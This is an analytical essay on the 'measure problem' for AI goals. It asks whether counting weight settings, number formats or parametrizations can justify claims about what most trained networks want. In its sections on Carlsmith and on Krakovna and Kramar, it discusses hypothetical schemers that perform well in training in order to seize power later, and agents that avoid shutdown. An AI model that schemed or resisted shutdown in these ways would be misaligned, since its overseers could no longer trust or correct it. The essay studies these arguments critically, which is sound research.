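# Does fixing an architecture and a training run give a well-defined measure over an AI's possible goals?

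## Why "most possible minds" needs a measure

The measure problem for possible minds is that there is no non-arbitrary way to say what share of all possible minds, or of all possible goals, has some property. In mathematics, a measure assigns a size to each set of possibilities, so that the sizes of sets that do not overlap add up. Length, area and simple counts are all measures. A measure that gives the whole a size of 1 is a probability distribution.

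Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that most possible minds have goals unlike human ones, and that an artificial mind will therefore probably have such goals too. But "most" makes sense only under some measure, and the space of all minds has no built-in measure. One proposed solution is to consider only the goals that a given neural network could acquire through a given training process. The network's structure and the random inputs to its training are definite, so the hope is that the share of those goals that are unlike human ones is definite too.

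### From a vast space to a majority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, drew the best-known picture of the space of possible minds in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, now on the site Read the Sequences. He asked readers to imagine a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which are perhaps far cleverer than people but still people in some recognizable sense. Around that is a wider region of whatever those minds might grow into. All these regions sit inside a large sphere of minds in general, which also includes AIs too odd for any of the inner regions. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia.

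He concluded that one should not generalize over the whole space of possible minds. Even among minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits, a claim that all of them share some property has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has it has just as many chances to be true. The essay makes no claim about what most minds are like. A later, shorter version, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, starts from a billion yes-or-no design choices and leaves room for claims about "most" designs, but it gives no rule for checking them.

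Bensinger (2023) went further in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which lists premises for the conclusion that advanced AI will destroy humanity. One premise, "Values Aren't Shared By Default", is about AI systems that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people do. According to Bensinger, if nobody tries to align such systems, that is, to give them the goals their makers intend, then with very high probability they will not share human values. Bensinger cited Yudkowsky's essay and several other sources in support, with the gloss that goals vary enormously across possible minds.

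The variety of possible minds does not by itself determine how probable any kind of mind is. A bag can hold marbles of a thousand colours and still be nine-tenths red. Inferring "very probably unlike ours" from "vast and varied" requires a measure of how much of the space human-like goals occupy, and a reason to think that real AIs are distributed according to that measure. The areas in Yudkowsky's diagram show only which class contains which.

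The most obvious measure, one that gives every mind equal weight, is impossible over the space of all minds. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) equates minds with software and proves that there are infinitely many of them. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so the set of all programs is countable, and their probabilities must sum to 1. But if every program has the same probability *p*, the sum is zero when *p* is zero, and when *p* is greater than zero, any collection of more than 1/*p* programs already has a total above 1.

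Comparing numbers does not help either. If one program has human-like goals, then infinitely many do, because a programmer can pad it with useless instructions without changing its behaviour. The same is true of programs without such goals, so both classes are countably infinite and neither has more members. The share of programs with human-like goals among the first thousand on a list, then the first million, and so on may approach a limit, but that limit depends on the order of the list. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if they are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and a third are even if they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, although both lists contain every number once.

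Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits makes the set of possible minds finite, so each mind can be given equal weight. But just over half of all bit strings up to a given length have exactly that length. An equal-weight count therefore depends mostly on the longest strings the chosen limit allows, and on which minds the chosen code assigns to them.

Unequal weights work better. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) described the standard construction, in which a machine reads a program one bit at a time and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each extra bit halves the program's probability. Someone still has to choose the machine. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger used roughly this type of weighting for plans rather than minds. He considered a plan drawn at random from all writable plans, weighted by length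 "in any extant formal language", on the condition that it would achieve something as hard as a fast emulation of a whole human brain. He argued that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, since plans that ambitious tend to include seizing resources and removing threats. A critic can at least see what measure he used. He also claimed that the answer is the same in every language, but he supported this with general reasons and no calculation.

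### Bertrand's chord

A continuous space, such as the points of a disc, has the opposite problem, because it admits infinitely many probability distributions and nothing in the space itself picks one out. People usually choose one using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when no reason favours any of them. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that equal probabilities suit dice for physical reasons, since people make dice as near-perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Without a randomizer of that kind, only the principle itself supports assigning equal probabilities.

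The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic counterexample in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre.

One way to choose a chord is to pick both endpoints at random on the circle. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint, the chord is longer than a side when the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3. A second way is to pick a radius, pick a point on it at random, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side when the point lies on the half of the radius nearer the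 centre, so the probability is 1/2. A third way is to pick a point at random in the disc and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side when the point falls in an inner disc with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The three methods give different distributions for the distance *d* of the chord from the centre. The probability that *d* is less than some value *t* is (2/π)·arcsin *t* with random endpoints, *t* with a random point on a radius, and *t*² with a random midpoint. Each method treats one quantity (endpoints, distances or midpoints) as uniformly distributed, which makes the distributions of the other two non-uniform. Since one event cannot have three probabilities, the principle of indifference contradicts itself as a general rule.

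Philosophers and physicists have tried to rescue the principle of indifference, mostly by arguing either that the question has one correct reading or that it is actually several different questions. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, concluded that one of these strategies fails outright and that there is no reason to expect the other to succeed. On his account, the paradox still refutes the general principle. The paradox doesn't arise when a known procedure produces the chord. If a machine draws chords by picking random endpoints, the answer is 1/3, and we can calculate it without the principle.

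Goals raise the same problem as the chords. "A random goal" could mean a random program that ranks outcomes, a random ordering of the outcomes, or a random number attached to each outcome, and these may give human-like goals different probabilities. Trained networks are appealing here because there is an actual procedure for producing them.

### How training produces a network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula that turns input numbers, which may represent text or an image, into output numbers. Its architecture specifies how many units it has, which units feed into which, and what operation each performs. This fixes everything except the weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. A weight setting is a choice of value for every weight. Recent large models have billions of weights or more.

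Training begins with chance. The software draws a starting value for every weight from an initialization distribution, often a narrow bell curve around zero. It then runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus gives the gradient, which is to say, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

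new weight = old weight − step size × (rate of change of the loss with that weight)

This is gradient descent, and a large run repeats it many times. When the batches are chosen randomly, it is called stochastic gradient descent. When the network acts in an environment, as a game-playing program does, training often replaces the loss with a reward for good results, and the steps go towards more reward.

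All the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, come from a generator initialized with a single number, the seed. Running the same code with the same seed produces the same network, as long as the hardware does the arithmetic the same way. Changing the seed usually changes the weights. Training is thus closer to Norton's dice than to Bertrand's bare question, since somebody built the randomizer and can run it again.

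### The counting argument for schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applied the reasoning about "more" and "most" to trained networks. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as a means to gaining power later. He put the probability of getting one at about 25% if current training methods, extended to long, realistic tasks, produce a somewhat better than human-level model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. One source of that worry is a counting argument, which is narrower than the argument about all minds because it applies only to the models left after training removes those that score badly.

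Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly. It has to value gold coins in the episode, something very closely correlated with getting them, or the reward itself. A schemer can value paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, as long as it thinks that scoring well now will give it power later. In this sense, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

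Carlsmith called the direct inference from the numbers to the probability the strict counting argument, and he did not accept it as it stood. It treats gradient descent as if it drew uniformly from a pool of individual models, although schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may well affect which training produces. Carlsmith compared the case to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Chinese food is ten times as likely as Mexican when we are indifferent between restaurants, but equally likely when we are indifferent between cuisines. Bertrand's contradiction arises in the same way, from applying indifference to different descriptions of the same options.

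The strict version can also neglect how much training narrows the range of possible goals. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Carlsmith supposed, for illustration, that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to offset the imbalance, and the largest runs may take more than a million. So even a huge ratio of goals tells us little about the outcome until we know which way training pushes and how hard. The example does not show that training pushes against schemers.

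Carlsmith was moved by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. It holds that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still score highly, so without a strong reason to think that training will avoid them, the possibility deserves substantive weight. The number of goals still matters in this version. Carlsmith would not give similar weight to the idea that a model plays along to get its developers a raise, because that requires one peculiar goal. He described the hazy version as "unprincipled and informal", which is fair, because it avoids Bertrand's contradiction by giving up on any particular number.

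In a footnote, he granted that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs "an actual measure" rather than a count, though a real computer has only finitely many possible weight settings. That finite set of settings provides the outline of a solution.

### Representable, training-compatible and reachable goals

The restricted space could contain the goals that are representable, training-compatible or reachable. A goal is representable if some weight setting of the given architecture produces behaviour that pursues it. It is training-compatible if that behaviour also fits the training data. It is reachable if the training process has a non-zero probability of producing a network that pursues it.

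*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) formally defines the training-compatible set. It treats a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the environment. The set contains every list under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state that occurs in training. The definition leaves out the architecture, so the set may include goals that a particular network could not represent. The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both training-compatible. When experimenters later put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

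Whether a goal is reachable also depends on the path training takes. Gradient descent cannot jump to a distant weight setting, even one that would score well, because it moves by tiny changes that must each be a local improvement. Carlsmith discussed a model that wants gold coins within the episode and might turn into one that wants gold coins over all time, and hence into a schemer. The second goal may fit the data perfectly, but it is much less clear that a chain of small improvements leads to it from the first. Training also often stops short of a perfect fit, so a run can end on a goal that is not strictly training-compatible. And if the initialization distribution gives some chance to nearly every weight setting, a run could in principle start on almost any goal by luck and stay there. Knowing which goals are reachable is therefore of little use without knowing how probable each one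 is.

Krakovna and Kramar obtained probabilities by assuming that training picks the learned goal uniformly from the training-compatible set. They considered an agent in a new situation that can either shut down or carry on. For any goal that favours shutting down, swapping the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training data equally well because neither state occurred in training. If there are *n* such repeatable states, at least *n* goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown, a share of at least *n*/(*n* + 1), or 90% when *n* is 9. The proof also requires other simplifying conditions, including that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards and cannot reach any state from training in the new situation.

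The swapping argument is sound, but it relies on a uniform draw to turn a share of goals into a probability, and Krakovna and Kramar listed that draw among the assumptions that later work should examine. Taken literally, the uniform draw does not define a probability distribution. Doubling every reward in a list leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so the set is unbounded, and equal weight over an unbounded region never totals 1. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that goals are equally likely if they differ only by a swap of rewards among the unvisited states. This is a tidier form of the principle of indifference, and nothing in gradient descent guarantees it.

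### Four tests for the cure

Fixing an architecture and a training process cures the measure problem only if the resulting measure passes four tests.

1. Does the total come to 1? Equal weights over all programs fail here, and so does a uniform draw from an unlimited set of reward lists.

2. Is the measure free of arbitrary choices? All three of Bertrand's distributions have a total of 1, so passing the first test is not enough. Something other than the taste of the person arguing has to pick the measure out, as the machine does when it draws chords by a known method.

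3. Does it apply to goals, and not only to weights? A training run delivers a weight setting. To speak of the probability of a goal, one also needs a rule for saying which goal a given network has, if it has one at all, and two people with different rules could read different shares off the same collection of networks.

4. Does it cover the case at issue? Worries about AI are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. A measure for one architecture and one training process describes the networks which that process yields, and the choice among all the runs that developers might carry out could bring the original problem back one level up.

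## Counting a finite set of weight settings

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A 16-bit weight can take at most 2^16, or 65,536, values, so a network with *N* such weights has at most 2^(16*N*) weight settings. Because this number is finite, the simplest way to get a well-defined measure is to give every setting an equal share of the total. The measure of a property is then the fraction of settings that have it.

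Suppose a toy network scores an option as *w*₁ × coins + *w*₂ × effort, where each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, giving nine possible settings. More coins raise the score in three settings, lower it in three, and make no difference in the other three, so each of these three effects occurs in exactly one third of the settings.

Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits was an early step toward counting a finite set. A network with 62.5 billion 16-bit weights takes up exactly that much memory. Fixing the architecture removes the two choices that undermined his count, because all the weight settings of one network have the same length and the architecture determines what each string of bits computes.

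Carlsmith wrote in his footnote on measures that the finite set of settings would allow a more literal count "if necessary", but he did not attempt one. Such a count would be of weight settings, while his argument is about goals.

### The discretization trick

Machine learning theorists have also used the finiteness of computer memory to work out how many training examples a learner needs before its error on those examples is a reliable guide to its error on new ones. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) calls this the "discretization trick".

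A hypothesis is a candidate rule for labelling examples. If errors are scored between 0 and 1, the chance that a hypothesis's average error on *m* random examples differs from its expected error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2*m*ε²). For a class of |*H*| hypotheses, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of these bounds, 2|*H*|·exp(−2*m*ε²). If |*H*| is finite, enough examples make this bound as small as we like. But even a very simple class can be infinite. The textbook's example is the class of rules that output 1 for numbers above a threshold θ and −1 for numbers below it, where θ can be any real number.

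In practice, the computer will probably store θ in something like 64 bits, so there are at most 2^64 thresholds. A class with *d* parameters has at most 2^(64*d*) hypotheses. To get within ε of the best hypothesis in the class, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is then enough to have

(128*d* + 2·log(2/δ)) / ε²

examples. For one threshold, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 13,500.

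Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David warn that the bound is deficient because it depends on how the machine represents real numbers. The problem is mild for their purpose, because only the logarithm of the count enters the formula. Storing θ in 16 bits instead of 64 lowers the bound to about 3,900 examples, and can never lower it by more than a factor of four. The proof also doesn't assume that the hypotheses are equally probable, since it covers all of them at once. A counting argument about goals, however, treats shares of the count as probabilities, so a change in representation has its full effect.

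### One weight, two measures

The bfloat16 format, which Google developed for machine learning, shows how large that effect can be. One of its 16 bits holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and seven hold a fraction. Apart from zero and some extremely small numbers, the value is

± (1 + fraction/128) × 2^(exponent − 127).

The highest of the 256 exponents is reserved for infinities and error codes, which leaves 2 × 255 × 128 = 65,280 bit patterns for finite numbers.

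Ten exponents, each with 128 fractions and two signs, give 2,560 patterns with a magnitude from 2^-10 (about 0.001) up to but not including 1, or 3.9% of the total. If the weight instead has a uniform density on the interval from −1 to 1, the same range has 99.9% of the probability, because it leaves out only magnitudes below 2^-10. For a network of 1,000 independent weights, the chance that all of them lie in the range is about 10^-1407 if every pattern is equally likely and 0.38 if the density is uniform.

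The two measures disagree because floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced. There are 128 positive patterns from 1/2 up to 1, and the same number from 1/1024 up to 1/512 and from 2^100 up to 2^101. The first measure gives each pattern equal probability, which is almost the same as treating the logarithm of the magnitude as uniform. About half of all patterns have a magnitude of 1 or more, and a quarter have a magnitude of at least 2^64, or about 18 quintillion. The second measure treats the weight itself as uniform, so Bertrand's problem arises again even though the set is finite.

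Real networks follow neither measure. In *LCT*, a paper on compressing networks during training, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the six largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. In each group, 9 to 11 exponents accounted for at least 99% of the weights. If every pattern were equally likely, those exponents would account for about 4%. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), on a related compression method, reports that only around 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the weights of recent language models.

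Even before training, a network whose starting weights come from a bell curve is far from a random pattern of bits. Zhu and colleagues calculated that numbers drawn from a standard bell curve and rounded to bfloat16 carry about 10.5 bits of information each, while equally likely patterns would carry almost 16. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) found that the weights of trained models are spread unevenly over the available codes even in 4-bit formats.

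### The count in other formats

Bfloat16 is one of many formats. In NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), each 4-bit element is ±0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. The actual weight is this element multiplied by a scale that 16 neighbouring weights share and by a second scale for the whole array. Ternary weights are even more restricted and can only be −α, 0 or α for some number α. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) gives the size of such a weight as log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

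For 1,000 weights, there are about 10^4815 settings in bfloat16, 10^1204 in the 4-bit format with its scales held fixed, and 10^477 with three values. The shares change too, as the same range of magnitudes shows:

| Storage of each weight | Patterns per weight | Share from 2^-10 up to 1 | Chance for all of 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.5% | 10^-2311 |
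| bfloat16 | 65,280 | 3.9% | 10^-1407 |
| float16 (five exponent bits) | 63,488 | 32% | 10^-491 |
| 16 bits, evenly spaced from −1 to 1 | 65,536 | 99.9% | 0.38 |
| 4-bit elements, total scale 1 | 16 | 12.5% | 10^-903 |
| 4-bit elements, total scale 1/8 | 16 | 87.5% | 10^-58 |
| Three values: −1/2, 0, 1/2 | 3 | 67% | 10^-176 |

The spacing of the values matters more here than their number. Ordinary 32-bit floating point has the same eight exponent bits as bfloat16, so it gives the same 3.9%, even though it has about 65,000 times as many patterns. Three different 16-bit formats give 3.9%, 32% and 99.9%.

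The share of settings in which the toy network is indifferent to coins also depends on the number format. The network is indifferent when *w*₁ is zero, which happens in a third of the settings with three values and an eighth of those with 4-bit elements. In bfloat16, which also has one pattern for +0 and one for −0, the share is 1 in 32,640.

Because of those two zeros, we also have to choose whether to count bit patterns or distinct weights. The choice hardly matters in bfloat16, but it matters more in formats with shared scales. For example, the elements 1 and 2 with a scale of 2 encode the same weights as the elements 2 and 4 with a scale of 1, so counting bit patterns would count the same weight setting twice.

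A single training run can use several number formats. This is a problem for a defender of counting who says that the format is a fact about the machine, so we should count in whichever one the run uses. NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-parameter model with a main copy of the weights in 32 bits, which the software rounded to 4 bits for most of the heavy arithmetic. The engineers also kept 16% of the linear layers, where most of that arithmetic happens, in bfloat16, because training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with an 8-billion-parameter model, which diverged after 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) when all the layers were in 4 bits.

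The main copy and the rounded copy give different counts. Suppose the scale is fixed at 1 and the software rounds each 32-bit number to the nearest 4-bit value, with anything beyond ±6 set to ±6. About 98% of the finite 32-bit patterns then become 0, 6 or −6, while only 25% of the 4-bit patterns represent those values. NVIDIA's software adjusts the scales to the weights, so the figures for a real run would differ, but someone would still have to decide which copy to count.

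### How little behaviour depends on the format

By most measures, changing the format does not transform what a network does, which makes such swings in the count harder to accept. After training on 10 trillion tokens, NVIDIA's model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while a version trained in 8 bits scored 62.62%. NVIDIA's model did somewhat worse on code, scoring 56.67% against 59.52%. Agrusa and colleagues improved the recipe and trained two models on a trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15% of the layers in bfloat16. The final training loss was within 0.81% of a full bfloat16 run for the 30-billion-parameter model and within 1.2% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

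The evidence on three-valued weights is thinner. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) cites BitNet and TriLM, two families of models trained with three-valued weights from the start, as proof that such models can match full-precision ones. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* studied networks small enough for a microcontroller. The performance lost by using three-valued weights shrank with longer training for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but not for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. That comparison is shaky because the rounding was unequal and one of the baselines was untuned.

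One can also round a network's weights after training. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded most of the bfloat16 weights of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, directly to 4 bits. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues found that a trained network tolerates a change of format partly because the new rounding error at each layer tends to cancel some of the error from earlier layers. The closeness of the rounded weights to the originals is not a sufficient explanation, because rounding changed the weights of an untrained network of the same design by nearly the same proportion, yet the resulting error in its final internal state was 5.5 times as large. A count over all weight settings consists mostly of networks that never went through training, and we have no reason to expect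 them to tolerate a change of format equally well.

Rounding also causes some changes that accuracy doesn't measure. In the same experiment, the model's top-ranked next token differed at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model and its rounded version both answer 60% of questions correctly, the questions that both get right could make up anywhere from 20% to 60% of the test. They rounded four models to between 8 and 2 bits and found that individual answers usually changed even where overall accuracy held steady. The statistics of the weights stayed close to the original from 8 bits down to 5 and became badly distorted at 3 and 2.

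In *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias*, Kurtskhalia (2026) came closer to measuring preferences by asking models questions with several acceptable answers. Reducing an 8-billion-parameter model's weights to 4 bits made two of its answers to the same question 5.1 percentage points more likely to recommend the same brand. The model gave its most common answer to each question more often, but neither it nor two larger models shifted towards stereotypes.

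None of these experiments measured goals, and they compared individual models, not the full range of networks that a training process could produce. They could also have missed a small difference in a rarely tested disposition. But nothing in their results suggests that changing the format multiplies the probability of any kind of behaviour by a factor close to 10^900, which is roughly how much the rows of the table differ. Counting every weight setting equally is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce.

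### Which tests a finite count passes

Any finite set of weight settings passes the first of the four tests because its settings can have shares that add up to 1, and every subset then has a definite share.

Counting the settings fails the second test. The hardware limits which settings exist, but it does not require them to be equally probable, and the equal shares depend on a format that engineers chose for speed and memory. Including the format in the definition of the architecture would settle which settings to count, but it would give no reason to treat them as equally likely.

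A finite count passes the third test only with a rule for reading goals off weight settings, and the bits do not contain one. Even before considering goals, one could count each function the network can compute once, instead of counting each setting once. On the fourth test, a count for one architecture in one format gives no information about the next architecture or format. Formats are still changing, and NVIDIA says that in 2025 it became the first to train a language model with billions of parameters in 4 bits on trillions of tokens.

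## How the choice of coordinates changes the measure

Storing weights with unlimited precision would end the dependence on number formats, but we would still have to choose a measure. We can describe the same network in many coordinate systems, or parametrizations, and a distribution that is uniform in one is usually not uniform in another.

### One family of functions, three answers

Suppose a weight *w* depends on another number *u* through a smooth, increasing function, *w* = *g*(*u*). If *u* has probability density *q*(*u*), a short interval of length d*u* carries a probability of *q*(*u*)·d*u*. On the scale of *w*, the same interval has length *g*′(*u*)·d*u*, where *g*′ is the slope of *g*. The probability has not changed, so the density of *w* must be

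*p*(*w*) = *q*(*u*) / *g*′(*u*), where *w* = *g*(*u*).

With several weights, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. It is the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches a small volume.

Take the functions *f*(*x*) = *wx* with *w* between 0 and 1. How likely is *w* to be below 1/2? The answer depends on which numbers we treat as uniform between 0 and 1:

| Uniform numbers | Density of *w* | Probability that *w* is below 1/2 |
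|---|---|---|
| *w* itself | 1 | 0.50 |
| *u*, where *w* = *u*² | 1/(2√*w*) | 0.71 |
| *u* and *v*, where *w* = *uv* | −ln *w* | 0.85 |

In the second row, *w* is below 1/2 when *u* is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the third, the pairs whose product is below *t* cover an area of *t* − *t*·ln *t* in the unit square, which is 0.85 when *t* is 1/2. All three rows cover the same functions but give different probabilities, as in Bertrand's chord problem. Setting *w* = *u*^*k* gives a probability of (1/2)^(1/*k*), which can be any number between 0 and 1, depending on *k*.

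Changing coordinates leaves the probability of every set of functions unchanged if we convert the density with the formula. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows that results based on gradients and curvature also stay consistent if we state a metric, a rule for measuring distances between nearby weight settings, and convert it along with the weights. But this works for any metric, so consistency does not determine which one to start with.

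Leaving the metric unstated can cause large errors. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network and estimated its marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models that averages their fit to the data over possible weights. They then rewrote the network using weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of a set of weights separately. The fit was the same, but naively recomputing the score lowered its logarithm from −212.7 to −227.1, so the score itself fell by a factor of nearly two million.

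### Infinite volume in ReLU networks

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A ReLU with input *x*, incoming weight *w* and outgoing weight *a* contributes *a*·max(0, *wx*) to the output. Multiplying *w* by any positive number and dividing *a* by the same number leaves this contribution unchanged for every input. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes this for networks with one hidden layer, where the number can be chosen separately for each hidden unit.

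All positive pairs (*a*, *w*) whose product lies between 0.9 and 1.1 compute nearly the same function. On a graph with *a* on the horizontal axis, these pairs form a band of height 0.2/*a*. The band's area between *a* = 1 and *a* = 10 is 0.2·ln 10, or about 0.46. Every further tenfold stretch adds the same area, so the total is infinite. The pairs with a product between 0.4 and 0.6 also have infinite area. We therefore can't use plain volume, which extends area to more dimensions, to work out what share of the settings computes either function.

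Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved the general result in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). They were examining the idea that networks do better on new data when training ends in a flat minimum. One influential definition describes a flat minimum as a large connected region where the loss is low and nearly constant. Their proof starts with a small box of weight settings around a minimum. Multiplying the *n*₁ weights of the first layer by α and dividing the *n*₂ weights of the second by α changes the box's volume by a factor of α^(*n*₁ − *n*₂) but doesn't change the function that any setting in it computes. If the layers differ in size, an extreme α makes the box as large as we like. If they are the same size, a big enough α moves the box clear of the original, and repeating the move gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume.

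Every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers is therefore infinitely flat by this definition, whether or not the network generalizes well. Definitions based on curvature have a related problem. For the loss (*aw* − 1)², the curvature in the steepest direction at a minimum is 2(*a*² + *w*²). It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues concluded that flatness means little until someone specifies and justifies the parametrization, not that it is irrelevant. The same is true of a claim that some kind of goal takes up most of the volume.

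In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found infinite volumes in real networks and avoided them by replacing plain volume with the initialization distribution, which has a total of 1. But this distribution gives equivalent settings different densities. If each weight follows a standard bell curve, the density at (10, 0.1) is about 5 × 10^-22 times the density at (1, 1).

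Another way is to merge equivalent parameter settings. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all rescaled versions of a network as a single point and defines flatness on the space of these points. This removes the redundancy Dinh and colleagues exploited, but the definition still assumes a fixed metric on the new space. In the small example, merging all pairs (*u*, *v*) with the same product leaves only *w*, and we still have to decide whether to treat *w*, its square root or its logarithm as uniformly distributed.

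A third reply is to measure how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its own size, so that rescaling the weights doesn't affect the result. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, confirmed that this "adaptive sharpness" has that property, but found that it predicted little. Across 56 image-recognition transformers, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports better results for a different measure on two small image datasets. That measure is independent of coordinates in theory, but the estimate used in practice is not exactly independent of them. Even a quantity that doesn't depend on coordinates at all may have little to do with how networks behave.

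### The Jeffreys prior

The Jeffreys prior is a well-known candidate in statistics for a coordinate-free measure over the settings themselves. It gives each setting a density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how quickly a model's output probabilities change as its weights change. As *Deep Reference Priors* (2022) explains, the Jeffreys prior assigns the same probability to a set of models however we parametrize them.

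Suppose the output of *f*(*x*) = *wx* has normally distributed noise with fixed variance. The Fisher information is then the same for every *w*, so the Jeffreys prior is uniform in *w* and the probability that *w* is below 1/2 is 0.50. If we write *w* as *u*², the Fisher information is proportional to *u*², so the Jeffreys prior has density 2*u*. The condition *w* < 1/2 becomes *u* < 1/√2, and its probability is still 0.50.

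The method fails when *w* = *uv*. We can raise *u* and lower *v* without changing the output, so the Fisher information matrix is singular, meaning its determinant is zero, at every setting. The formula therefore gives a density of zero everywhere, which is not a probability distribution. Rescaling ReLU units has the same effect, and Kristiadi and colleagues note that the Fisher information is singular in networks with more weights than necessary. Engineers usually avoid this by adding a small number to the diagonal of the matrix, but the same number has a different effect in different coordinates.

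In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe studied networks with one hidden layer in which the determinant is zero only at settings whose function a network with fewer hidden units could reproduce. The Jeffreys prior exists for these networks, but its density is zero at those settings. Watanabe concluded that it is useful for choosing model size, "but not for generalization". For predicting new data, he recommended a prior that is positive everywhere, including at those settings. If training favours simple functions, the Jeffreys prior is a poor guide to which functions training will find.

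The Jeffreys prior is the same in any coordinates, but it still requires a choice of inputs, because the Fisher information depends on them. Suppose the network is a classifier with one weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that answers "yes" to an input *x* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*wx*)). The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.52 that *w* is below 1/2 if every input is 1, and 0.90 if every input is 10. For a goal, the corresponding choice would be the range of situations in which to compare behaviour.

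### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed, studies models whose Fisher information is singular somewhere. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, describes how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as we demand a better fit. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version for the neighbourhood of a single minimum. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

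*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(*m* − 1),

where λ is the learning coefficient, *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, and *c* is a positive constant. When *m* is 1, halving a small ε halves the volume λ times over. For the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, λ is only 1/4, and far more of the nearby settings fit well when ε is small.

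Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. The volume itself changes, but it shrinks at the same rate because it lies between two fixed multiples of the old volume.

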